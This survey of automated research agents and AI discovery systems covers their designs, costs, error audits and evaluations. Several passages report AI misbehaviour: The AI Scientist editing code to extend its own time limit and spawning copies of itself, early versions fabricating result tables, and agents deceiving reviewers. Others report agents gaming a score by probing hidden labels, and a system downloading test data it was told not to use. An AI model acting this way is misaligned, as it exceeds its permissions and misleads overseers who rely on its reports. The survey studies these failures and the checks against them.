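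"Non-buggy" only means that the script finished and its plots passed inspection, and the search may even favor a script that is wrong. In some template-based runs, the developers found language models "cheating" by using information from the text they were supposed to predict, which made their scores deceptively good. A search that selects for good metrics would tend to keep such a script and pass it on to the next stage. Rerunning it with new random seeds wouldn't help, because every rerun would contain the same leak. The main protection here is the model's critique of the code, but the prompt for it asks for the biggest issue and rules out complaints about statistical rigor, because a later step is supposed to handle that.

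### Turning results into a paper

After the experiments, the model in the template-based version describes each plot in a notes file. Aider then uses these notes to fill in a blank LaTeX conference template, one section at a time. To add citations, the system searches Semantic Scholar in up to 20 rounds, compares the results with the draft, and writes a reason for including each paper. The reason guides how the text uses the citation, but it is a weaker safeguard than checking the citing sentence against a passage from the source.

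In the template-free version, a model first writes a script that redraws the final figures from the saved data files. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 then writes the whole manuscript in one pass, using the idea, summaries of the experiments, the plotting script and descriptions of the figures. To revise the draft, it also uses warnings from a LaTeX checker, lists of missing and unused figures, and comments from a vision-language model. The vision-language model receives each figure with its caption and the sentences that refer to it, and checks for unclear labels, captions that don't fit, and figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

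The figures are better protected from error than the prose because they are drawn from saved data, while the prose depends on a model's interpretation of the results. In the color study, a summary after stage 1 reported 69.6% accuracy on the combination of digit and color that the classifier handled worst, and called it a significant improvement. Two other scripts in the same stage had scored about 95% with the same method. The developers confirmed that the main numbers in the diffusion paper matched the logs, correctly rounded, but the text described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. It also named a type of graphics processor that the system hadn't used.

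### From proposal to workshop paper

The template-free version's best-known result is negative. The developers gave the system the theme of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on ideas that fail in practice. The system proposed adding a penalty during training to improve compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a new sum made of familiar digits. The penalty was meant to push a network toward representations built from reusable parts.

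The proposal was ambitious. It named two standard benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, as well as machine translation, the parsing of questions into formal queries, and comparisons with rival methods. The finished paper has none of these. It tests only short arithmetic expressions such as "3+4", on an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal vector called its hidden state. The paper defines the penalty as

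L_comp = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖²

where h_t is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols, and the sum runs over neighboring pairs. Training minimizes L_main + λ × L_comp, where L_main measures the error in the answers and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ thus discourages abrupt changes from one symbol to the next.

The system generated 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test answers right. Raising λ made the penalty term smaller, as it should, but didn't raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Adding more kinds of operators made the task harder with or without the penalty. The paper, "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization", concludes that such a penalty may conflict with learning the task. It was the only one of three submissions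 whose reviews put it above the workshop's acceptance threshold. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed in advance.

### Where its errors came from

When the developers checked the paper against its code, they found errors from several phases.

| Error | Where it entered | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Test expressions also appear in the training set | Experiment code | Comparing the two sets |
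| The text applies the penalty to hidden states, the code to embeddings | Writing | The training script |
| The text treats a variant with 100% accuracy as no better than the baseline | Writing | The figure next to it |
| A caption reports falling accuracy under a chart of rising loss | Writing | The same chart |
| The appendix lists settings that differ from those in the experiments | Writing | The scripts |
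| The text credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook | Citation search | The original 1997 paper |

The vision-language model missed both figure errors, even though it is given the figure, the caption and the surrounding text together. The developers suspect that the caption for the 100% variant was based on the conclusion in the text rather than on the plot.

The manuscript's confusion over what the penalty acts on is more serious. An embedding in this network is a learned vector for each symbol, the same wherever the symbol occurs, while the hidden state depends on everything the network has read so far. A penalty on embeddings pulls the vectors for digits and operators toward each other, and the paper gives no good reason why that should help with new combinations. The training script stores the embeddings in a variable called "hidden_states", which may have caused the mistake. Readers couldn't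 have known from the manuscript that the penalty acted on embeddings, and one workshop reviewer summarized it as acting on the hidden state.

The most serious problem is that the training and test data overlap. The paper states that the test expressions were "not seen during training", but the script drew both sets at random from the same small pool and never removed duplicates. Yamada and colleagues recreated the data ten times, using two operators and the digits 1 to 9, and found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

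Even the 57% figure looks too low. There are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions under those settings. The chance that a given one is missing from 1,000 random training examples is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test item should also be in the training set. The check probably arrived at 57% by counting each distinct expression once, since a random test set of 200 contains about 115 different expressions, or 57% of 200. With all four arithmetic operators there are 324 possible expressions, and about 95% of test items would still be in the training set.

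The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about new combinations, which it was meant to test. The penalty may well be useless, but this paper isn't evidence for that. A few lines of code could have compared the two sets before training. The language model's critique of the script could also have caught the problem, but later checks covered only the figures and the manuscript. To find the error, a reviewer who saw only the manuscript would have had to doubt a plain statement about the data or count the possible expressions.

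### Failures the developers report

Lu and colleagues list several common failures: naive or underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methodological rigor, errors in the experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Yamada and colleagues describe more specific failures in their supplement. The system often proposes very similar ideas in different runs, and its creative ideas are often too hard for it to implement. It struggles to set up fair comparisons, such as those between networks with the same number of parameters or the same computing time, so a method may seem better only because it used more resources. It sometimes misjudges which of two numbers is larger. Early versions invented whole tables of ablation results when they had no data for them. Explicit instructions reduced this, but the system still made up smaller details.

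When an experiment exceeded its time limit, The AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. One script kept launching new copies of itself, and another saved checkpoints that filled nearly a terabyte. The developers recommend running the system in an isolated environment with restricted internet access.

They also advise against taking the papers' scientific content at face value, and suggest treating the papers as hints of ideas that researchers could follow up. That seems right for these versions, which ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may make fewer coding mistakes, but a better model wouldn't by itself add a step that compares the manuscript with the code, which was needed to catch several of the workshop paper's errors.

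### What a paper costs

Yamada and colleagues put the cost of the template-based version at about $10 to $15 per paper. Their results for three templates show that the cost depends heavily on the model. Each model had 154 ideas in total, including the examples that people supplied.

| Model (2024) | Completed papers | Approximate total cost | Cost per completed paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | $750 | $9 |
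| GPT-4o | 43 | $900 | $21 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 | $30 | $0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66 | $360 | $5 |

GPT-4o was expensive partly because it had trouble writing LaTeX and left many papers unfinished. A low cost didn't necessarily mean good value, since the developers judged Llama's papers the worst and Claude's the best. The cost totals evidently leave out hardware, because each run of about 50 ideas used eight H100 processors for around 12 hours, which DeepSeek Coder's $10 per run wouldn't cover.

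A template-free run takes from several hours to 15 hours, the limit the developers set. *AI Scientist-v2*, a blog guide to the released code, estimates a few dollars for ideas, $15 to $20 for experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $5 for writing with o1, or around $25 per paper. The workshop paper cost more because the developers had the system run eight sets of experiments on its idea and produce 24 write-ups before they chose one. At the guide's prices, that comes to $240 to $280, excluding hardware and the developers' time.

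## Other designs for research-to-paper agents

Later developers kept The AI Scientist's basic sequence of idea, experiments, manuscript and review, but changed where a project starts, what the review is for, and how much of the work a fixed program controls. These choices also affect how much a reader can infer about the research from a paper's good score.

### Training a writer on a reviewer's scores

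The AI Scientist runs on language models that its developers didn't train. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model, CycleResearcher, to write papers that a second model, CycleReviewer, would score highly. They trained CycleReviewer on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers and their human reviews. They used 12,696 machine learning papers to train CycleResearcher to turn a list of references and abstracts into an outline and a full text.

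The training loop goes like this:

1. CycleResearcher gets a list of references and writes three papers from it.
2. CycleReviewer simulates several reviewers for each paper. Their average score, from 1 to 10, is the reward.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring papers become a training pair.
4. Training makes CycleResearcher more likely to write the first paper and less likely to write the second.
5. The updated model writes new papers, and the loop repeats.

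For each pair, step 4 minimizes

L = −log σ[ (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ] − λ log π(y_w|x)

where x is the list of references, y_w and y_l are the higher- and lower-scoring papers, |y| is a paper's length, π is the probability the model gives to a text, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constants β, γ and λ set the scale, the margin and the weight of the last term. The first term is small when the model clearly favors the better-scoring paper, and dividing by length stops long papers from losing just because they are long. The last term keeps the model practicing on good examples. Without it the model repeated itself, and its average score fell from 5.36 to 4.91.

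The reward measures how highly a model that imitates conference reviewers rates a manuscript. It can't measure whether the results are true, because Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher invent them to speed up training. They leave real experiments to separate coding models. As tested, then, CycleResearcher is a writing model and not a research-to-paper agent, although *Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the systems that run experiments.

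The missing experiments did little to lower the simulated reviewer's scores. The reviewer gave papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher an average of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers at a time and kept the best, the average rose to 7.02. Three human experts gave papers chosen this way 4.8, about two points less than the simulated reviewer, which had been used to train CycleResearcher. The experts gave The AI Scientist's papers 3.6, and the average for all ICLR 2024 submissions was 5.5.

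### Producing papers in volume

FARS, the Fully Automated Research System, runs its experiments, and its developers kept all 166 papers it finished. The company Analemma started the run on February 12, 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), and streamed it publicly. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe four stages: ideation, planning, experiments and writing. They gave the system nine broad topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it explore beyond them. Of the papers, 94 were on other topics.

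FARS's planning stage turns each proposal into an ordered list of experiments in a fixed format. A program sends them to a coding agent one at a time and, after the main experiments, checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis. If the idea fails, FARS can write up the negative result. Before drafting begins, another agent links each central claim to the experiments and files that support it.

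Early reports covered the first 100 papers. For these, Kong and colleagues report 228 hours and 11.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $104,000. Tang and colleagues later published totals for the whole run. Subtracting the early figures from these totals gives rough figures for the last 66 papers.

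| | First 100 papers | Last 66 papers | All 166 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 228 hours | 189 hours | 417 hours |
| Total cost | $104,000 | $82,000 | $186,000 |
| Time per paper | 2.3 hours | 2.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Tokens per paper | 114 million | 155 million | 130 million |
| Cost per paper | $1,040 | $1,240 | $1,120 |

The cost per paper didn't fall as the run went on, and may have risen by about a fifth. FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours by working on many projects at once on a cluster of 160 GPUs, so each paper took longer than that to produce. If all the GPUs had been busy throughout, each paper would have used about 400 GPU-hours.

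A complete collection is more informative than a few chosen examples. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer reviewers and gave them the code, logs and raw results as well as the manuscripts. Fifty-five people wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, scoring them from 0 to 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold. The average paper scored 3.23. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, two reached 6.

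At $1,120 each, the 140 reviewed papers cost about $157,000, or nearly $10,000 for each one that reached the threshold. That doesn't include the reviewers' time, which becomes substantial when a system produces more papers than anyone wants to read. Reviewers rated presentation above both soundness and contribution, so writing wasn't the main problem. They criticized the experiments in 93% of the reviews, most often for covering too few datasets or settings.

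### Starting from a published problem

FARS chose its own questions, and many of the answers were too narrow to matter. A system that starts from published work gets a question that other researchers already care about, and usually a method to compare against. AI-Researcher starts from a set of reference papers. Tang and colleagues tested it on tasks drawn from 22 published papers, with their references and datasets, and on more open-ended versions of those tasks. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a single paper and tries to improve on its method, as a supervisor might ask a new student to do.

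ScientistTwo, a Google system from September 2026, goes much further with this approach. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, gave it 107 papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and for each one it tried to beat the published method. It ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.8 for most of the coding. For each problem, it works as follows:

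1. It lists the published method's weaknesses and proposes ideas to fix them. It ranks the ideas by novelty, although it retrieves only two papers when it checks for this.
2. A coding agent reproduces the published method on a small part of the benchmark, which gives a baseline.
3. The agent implements an idea and compares it with the baseline. A critic rejects the idea, asks for tuning, or sends it on to the full benchmark, where it has to beat the published result.
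4. For up to four rounds, the system tests one of its original ideas alongside a new one based on the logs so far. It then picks the best idea that worked.
5. It runs ablations to find out where the gain comes from.
6. PaperOrchestra writes the manuscript, and an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores it. If the score is below 8, the system plans experiments that answer the criticisms, runs them and revises the paper, up to twice. A final reviewer can send the idea itself back for more work.

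In step 5, ScientistTwo can reject a method that scores well. In one project on medical time series, its new method beat the published one on five of six metrics, but the ablations traced most of the gain to label smoothing and another general training technique, so ScientistTwo rejected the idea. AutoSOTA, which only tries to raise a chosen score, had reported a 4.45% improvement on the same problem from a larger network and label smoothing. Label smoothing helped in both systems, but ScientistTwo was also checking whether its explanation for the gain was right.

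The same feedback can transform an idea. For a method that detects images unlike those in its training data, ScientistTwo proposed five elaborate components, including one that rotates the features of different network layers into alignment. The rotation improved the result by only 0.01%, so the system dropped it and replaced the other components with simpler ones. The method is still named Procrustes-DS, after the discarded rotation.

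### What ScientistTwo's results measure

ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, or 80%. The average relative improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains raised the average. Both figures leave out the 21 failures and depend on the choice of metric. Procrustes-DS cut the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected from 3.76% to 2.17%, a relative improvement of 42%. On another standard measure, it improved from 99.30 to 99.56, or 0.3%.

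Beating published methods on this scale is a substantial result, and it required working code and real experiments. But the system picks the best of several ideas by benchmark results and then reports results on the same benchmarks, so some of the gain may be due to luck. The count also doesn't measure importance. Nam and colleagues list fundamentally new theory, beyond what they call local refinements of algorithms, as a goal for future work.

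The automated review scores call for more caution because the system had used one reviewer's comments to revise the papers. That reviewer, ScholarPeer, gave the 86 papers an average of 7.5 and accepted 92% of them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, gave them an average of 5.7 and accepted 72%. Nam and colleagues report the average scores at each step for the 49 papers based on ICML problems.

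| Version of the paper | ScholarPeer, used for revision | Stanford Agentic Reviewer, not used |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| After one round of rebuttal | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The first round seems to have helped a little in general, since the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate also rose, from 49% to 73%. The second round improved results only with ScholarPeer. The Stanford reviewer also gave higher scores to the human-written ICML papers that had supplied the problems, averaging 6.1. However, its scores don't separate accepted and rejected papers sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave accepted ICLR 2025 papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34.

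Nine human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted human papers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally good, and the overall score was 3.0. The reviewers preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly preferred the human papers' methods (2.9). These ratings are better evidence of quality than the automated scores, though they cover only problems that ScientistTwo had solved.

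Nam and colleagues also audited the 49 ICML-based papers for integrity, using four checks introduced with ScientistOne, an earlier Google system. Their system has its own agents for finding and repairing such problems, so they report results with and without the repairs.

| Check | Without repairs | With repairs | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code gives the reported scores | 50 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 | A flawed experiment that gives the same wrong number every time |
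| The code follows the rules of the task | 49 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 | A flaw that the rules don't cover |
| The references exist | 1,821 of 1,840 references | 1,814 of 1,814 | A real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it |
| The method section matches the code | 39 of 50 papers | 49 of 49 | A poor method with an accurate description |

The first row has one more paper without repairs because the system discards any paper whose code breaks the rules, and one did. The most useful finding is in the last row: without a specific check, about a fifth of the papers described a method that differed from the code. The repair rewrites the text to fit the code, so the paper accurately describes what was done, but the experiment may still not be the one the idea required.

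These checks would have caught some of the errors in The AI Scientist's workshop paper on arithmetic, such as the confusion between embeddings and hidden states. They could have missed the overlap between the paper's training and test data, because rerunning the script would have reproduced the same misleading accuracy.

Some problems are easier to find in the record of a run than in its final files. *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) describes a system with an "audit agent" that scientists can question about how the research was done. The developers used it on an earlier round of their own work and learned that the system had downloaded test data after being told not to.

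Because ScientistTwo is thorough, a run takes two to three days and costs about $3,765 for models and virtual machines, more than three times FARS's cost per paper.

### Building on earlier runs

Most of these systems start every project from scratch, so they can repeat ideas that have already failed. ScientistTwo can use its own output as the next starting point. On a tokenization problem, its first method improved on the published one by 10.9%, its second improved on the first by 9.6%, and its third improved on the second by 8.2%.

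AgentRxiv is a preprint server for AI agents. Copies of a system called Agent Laboratory upload their reports to it and retrieve those of others, so one run can use another's results. This can save later runs a lot of work, but it can also spread errors. If the student's label smoothing study had mistakenly measured calibration on the training photographs, later agents might treat its conclusion as settled and build on it.

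A shared record is safer if it includes failures and the status of each claim. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research agent that keeps a wiki for each project, with pages for papers, ideas, experiments and claims. Links between the pages record, for example, that an experiment supports or invalidates a claim. Before proposing ideas, the agent reads a summary that includes the ones it has already rejected. But each wiki covers only one project, so it wouldn't stop another group's agent from repeating a failure.

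### Fixed workflows or a general coding agent

FARS and ScientistTwo are large programs that control which agent acts next, what input it receives and when it may stop. Spark-to-Paper and ARIS need much less software of their own. Their core is a set of written instructions for an ordinary coding assistant such as Claude Code, which can already read files, run programs and search the web.

Spark-to-Paper consists of thirteen "skills" for tasks such as planning, finding citations, running experiments and reviewing. Each skill specifies the goal, the constraints, the tools and the files to produce, and the assistant decides how to do the work. Only the overall order of the tasks is fixed. Scripts check things that have a definite answer, such as whether a citation resolves or the manuscript compiles.

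The planning skill also chooses the datasets, baselines and metrics and draws up empty results tables before any experiment runs, so the assistant can't quietly change the test to suit the outcome. If the assistant can't support the research objective after seven cycles of experiments and revision, it writes a failure report and starts again with another idea. This is better than forcing a positive result, but readers also need the failure reports to judge whether the successful idea succeeded by chance.

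Qian and colleagues tested the system on eight topics. A paper took an average of 3.2 hours and cost $8.10, and 99.5% of the references existed. They then planted 36 unsupported claims in the source material. The full set of checks caught 33, compared with 5 when the draft was written in a single pass. These results are good evidence about citations and invented claims, but they don't measure whether the research was worth doing.

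Yang and colleagues make a stricter assumption, that "any long-term task performed by a single agent is unreliable." Their system, ARIS, has more than 65 skills in plain text files. By default, it pairs two models from different companies, for example a Claude model that does the work and a GPT model that reviews it. Models with different training should be less likely to share blind spots. The reviewer gets the files themselves rather than the first model's summary, which could pass on that model's mistakes.

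ARIS checks claims in three steps. A reviewer first inspects the evaluation code for problems such as reference answers that a model made up. The system then labels each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated. Finally, a reviewer with no memory of the earlier work compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw results. Yang and colleagues added these checks because the working model would otherwise use "various methods to deceive the reviewers" and raise its score.

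Yang and colleagues' main example is a single overnight run of about eight hours, in which ARIS launched more than 20 experiments, removed claims that the evidence didn't support, and raised its internal review score from 5.0 to 7.5. They don't generalize from this run, and they haven't yet tested whether a reviewer model from another company works better than one from the same company.

The main reason to use a fixed workflow is control. Tang and colleagues found that agents tend to rush through a long task in one pass and declare it finished too early. An agent may also add experiments that nobody asked for or change the criteria for success, which is hard to detect when the same agent reports the results. A program that assigns one task at a time and checks the output makes it harder for the agent to make such changes. It also makes runs easier to compare, because every project goes through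 the same steps.

Some evidence suggests that particular parts of a fixed workflow help. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) tests a multi-agent system on ten topics, removing one mechanism at a time. Without automatic repair of failed code, the system completed only six of the ten, even with three attempts at each. Removing the debate between agents reduced quality most. The step that separates genuine from fabricated results lowered the acceptance rate, so a developer who looked only at acceptance might have dropped it.

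The main argument for using written instructions instead of a large program is flexibility. Research rarely follows the same path twice, and a designer can't foresee every step. Qian and colleagues give the example of revising a draft, where one paper may need a reorganized argument and another may need new citations because a check failed. Written instructions are also easier to change, and people can use the same ARIS files in three coding assistants.

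A general coding agent should also gain more from better models than a fixed workflow would, because a workflow can hold a strong model to steps designed to make up for an older model's weaknesses. In one comparison, Claude Code with only brief guidelines produced papers for about $9 each, and the Stanford reviewer scored them slightly higher than papers from FARS, though that reviewer reads only the manuscript.

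The two designs overlap. FARS lets its coding agent use all its tools within each task, ScientistTwo hands its experiments to Claude Code, and Spark-to-Paper moves to the next stage only after its scripts pass. It is probably best to let the model decide how to do the research, since a better model can find better ways to run experiments. A separate program should probably control the checks, because a better model can also find better ways around checks it controls.

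## Autonomous discovery systems whose main product is not a paper

An autonomous discovery system can stop at a result, whereas a research-to-paper agent goes on to write a manuscript, even if nobody can quickly confirm what it reports. The method for choosing which results to keep therefore matters a lot in a discovery system. The check can be a program that computes a score, a laboratory experiment, or an expert who reads the output, and these differ greatly in how long they let a system run unattended.

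### Search scored by a program

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied it to open problems in mathematics and to Google's own computing systems. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. The search then repeats these steps:

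1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background material.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent, giving the exact lines to replace and the new ones.
4. The system applies the edits and scores the new program. Easy tests come first, and only promising candidates go on to the expensive ones.
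5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

The database keeps varied programs as well as high-scoring ones, since a mediocre program may contain an idea useful for a later edit. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation. The accumulated history matters, because results were significantly worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time.

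The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by improving a program that searches for such methods numerically. The scoring function rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest integer or half-integer, so that only exactly correct methods would pass.

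On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another rule, for dividing up large matrix multiplications, cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Novikov and colleagues set up both tasks so that a bad rule would waste time but wouldn't produce wrong results. The first rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the second changes how the work is divided but not the answer.

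AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that require experiments by hand. Its search is autonomous, but only after people have turned the question into a score, which takes expertise. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made progress and advised on how to formulate them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

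Karpathy's autoresearch is a much smaller example. It has three main files: the data preparation and scoring code, which stays fixed, a training script that the agent edits, and a page of instructions that a person edits. For each trial, the agent changes the script and trains a small language model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it wasn't trained on, measured in bits per byte:

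bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, B is the length of the text in bytes, and lower is better. If a new learning rate lowers the score from, say, 1.000 to 0.995, it stays in the script. If the score rises, the agent goes back to the previous version.

Training time is fixed, so a change can't win by training for longer, and measuring loss per byte instead of per token makes models with different vocabularies comparable. But a change that helps only in longer training will be rejected, and after hundreds of trials on the same text, some of the accepted changes may have scored well by chance. The 20 or so changes from Karpathy's two-day run also improved a model with twice as many layers, which is better evidence that they work than their original scores.

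### A research problem with a score

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported on agents that worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the main test, a small model labeled which of two chatbot responses was better, and a model about eight times its size learned from those imperfect labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

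PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If weak is 60%, student is 75% and ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.75.

Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in separate sandboxes. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to an outside server, which held the correct labels and returned only the score. In five days, or about 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 for roughly $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same problem and reached 0.23. However, the researchers were tuning four published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones, so the results aren't a fair comparison of their ability to come up with ideas.

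Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One, which had a PGR of 0.68, was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model labeled most confidently, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

The agents made faster progress when each began with a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, they soon converged on a few approaches. They did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they then ran full experiments before doing a small test of the assumption behind an idea. This supports letting the model decide how to do the research, at least when it doesn't control the scoring.

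Even then, the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. They also worked out hidden labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict.

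The 0.97 therefore partly reflects selection on the test set, and tests on other data and models are more informative. The best method also worked on the math and coding data, while another worked on math but failed on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system that its developer, Anthropic, uses for its products. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise, though they suspect their implementation was partly responsible. The agents can find methods that do well on a fixed test, but it is less clear how often those methods are useful elsewhere.

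In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad model behavior, such as deception and flattery. The methods significantly reduced the behaviors they targeted. But public benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. People still chose the research directions, a task the newsletter Import AI (2026) called the only meaningful human role in the weak-to-strong study.

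### Hypotheses ranked in a tournament

Google's AI co-scientist uses a language model to compare and rank hypotheses, because no program can score a new idea about what causes a disease. People decide which hypotheses to test in a laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a version that ran on Gemini 2.0.

A scientist writes a research goal with any constraints, such as which experimental techniques are available. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly through simulated debates. A second agent, which can search the web, reviews the hypotheses for errors and novelty. A third compares them in pairs in a tournament and picks each winner, often after another simulated debate. Other agents combine and refine the leading hypotheses, group similar ones, and summarize recurring criticisms for the next round.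 The scientist can add ideas or feedback at any point.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard system, the expected result for hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 32, beating an equally rated rival gains 16 points, while beating one rated 400 points higher gains 29.

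Over 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's output rose steadily the longer the system ran. This is weak evidence of better science, because the ratings depend on which outputs a language model picked as winners, and Gottweis and colleagues note that they don't measure independent ground truth. Experts also ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three general-purpose models on 11 problems from their own fields. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this is close to the 2.5 that each system would average if all four were equally good.

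The laboratory tests are more informative. In one project, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells in a dish. These were fairly safe suggestions that some earlier evidence supported. The system then proposed drugs that had no such evidence for this disease. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

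Gottweis and colleagues tested KIRA6 on four leukemia cell lines and one non-leukemia line, and measured the concentration that halved growth.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 that halved growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 |

The 18-fold difference between KG-1a and TK6 is promising, since a useful drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare other cells. However, it took more of the drug to inhibit the leukemia cell lines HL-60 and MOLM-13 than the control cells. Of seven drug combinations that the system proposed, five had a stronger joint effect than expected in one cell line and three did in another, but only two did in both.

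These experiments show that some of the candidates deserve further study. They can't separate the system's contribution from that of the oncologists, who chose which candidates to test. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery, and a drug that works in a dish may easily fail in patients.

In another test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but hadn't published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. This is the most impressive of the results, though the researchers had supplied a question they knew had an interesting answer.

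### Long data-analysis runs

Kosmos tests its own hypotheses, as far as an existing dataset allows. To keep a 12-hour run on course, it stores its findings in a shared record that Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model. After each cycle of up to ten tasks, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the record and uses it to choose the next tasks. The citations in its reports also come from this record. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, together involving 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

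In one run, Kosmos investigated why certain neurons in the mouse brain are vulnerable to aging. It found that Atp10a, a gene that makes a flippase, became less active in them with age. Flippases are proteins that help keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos then tested whether other flippase genes compensated, and found that nine of them had also become less active. It proposed that the fats end up on the outside of the cell, where they signal to immune cells to remove the neuron. It also found that the immune cells' genes for responding to that signal were more active. Mitchener and colleagues saw the same pattern, though weaker, in a second mouse dataset, and a comparable trend in data from people with Alzheimer's disease. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on patterns of gene activity, and nobody has yet tested whether restoring the flippases protects the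 neurons.

Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a Kosmos run does about four months of expert work. If a paper takes 15 minutes to read and an analysis takes two hours, 1,500 papers and 166 analyses take 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. Scientists who had worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate, 6.1 months on average. The 4.1-month figure measures activity more than value, since a good scientist might answer the same question after reading fifty papers.

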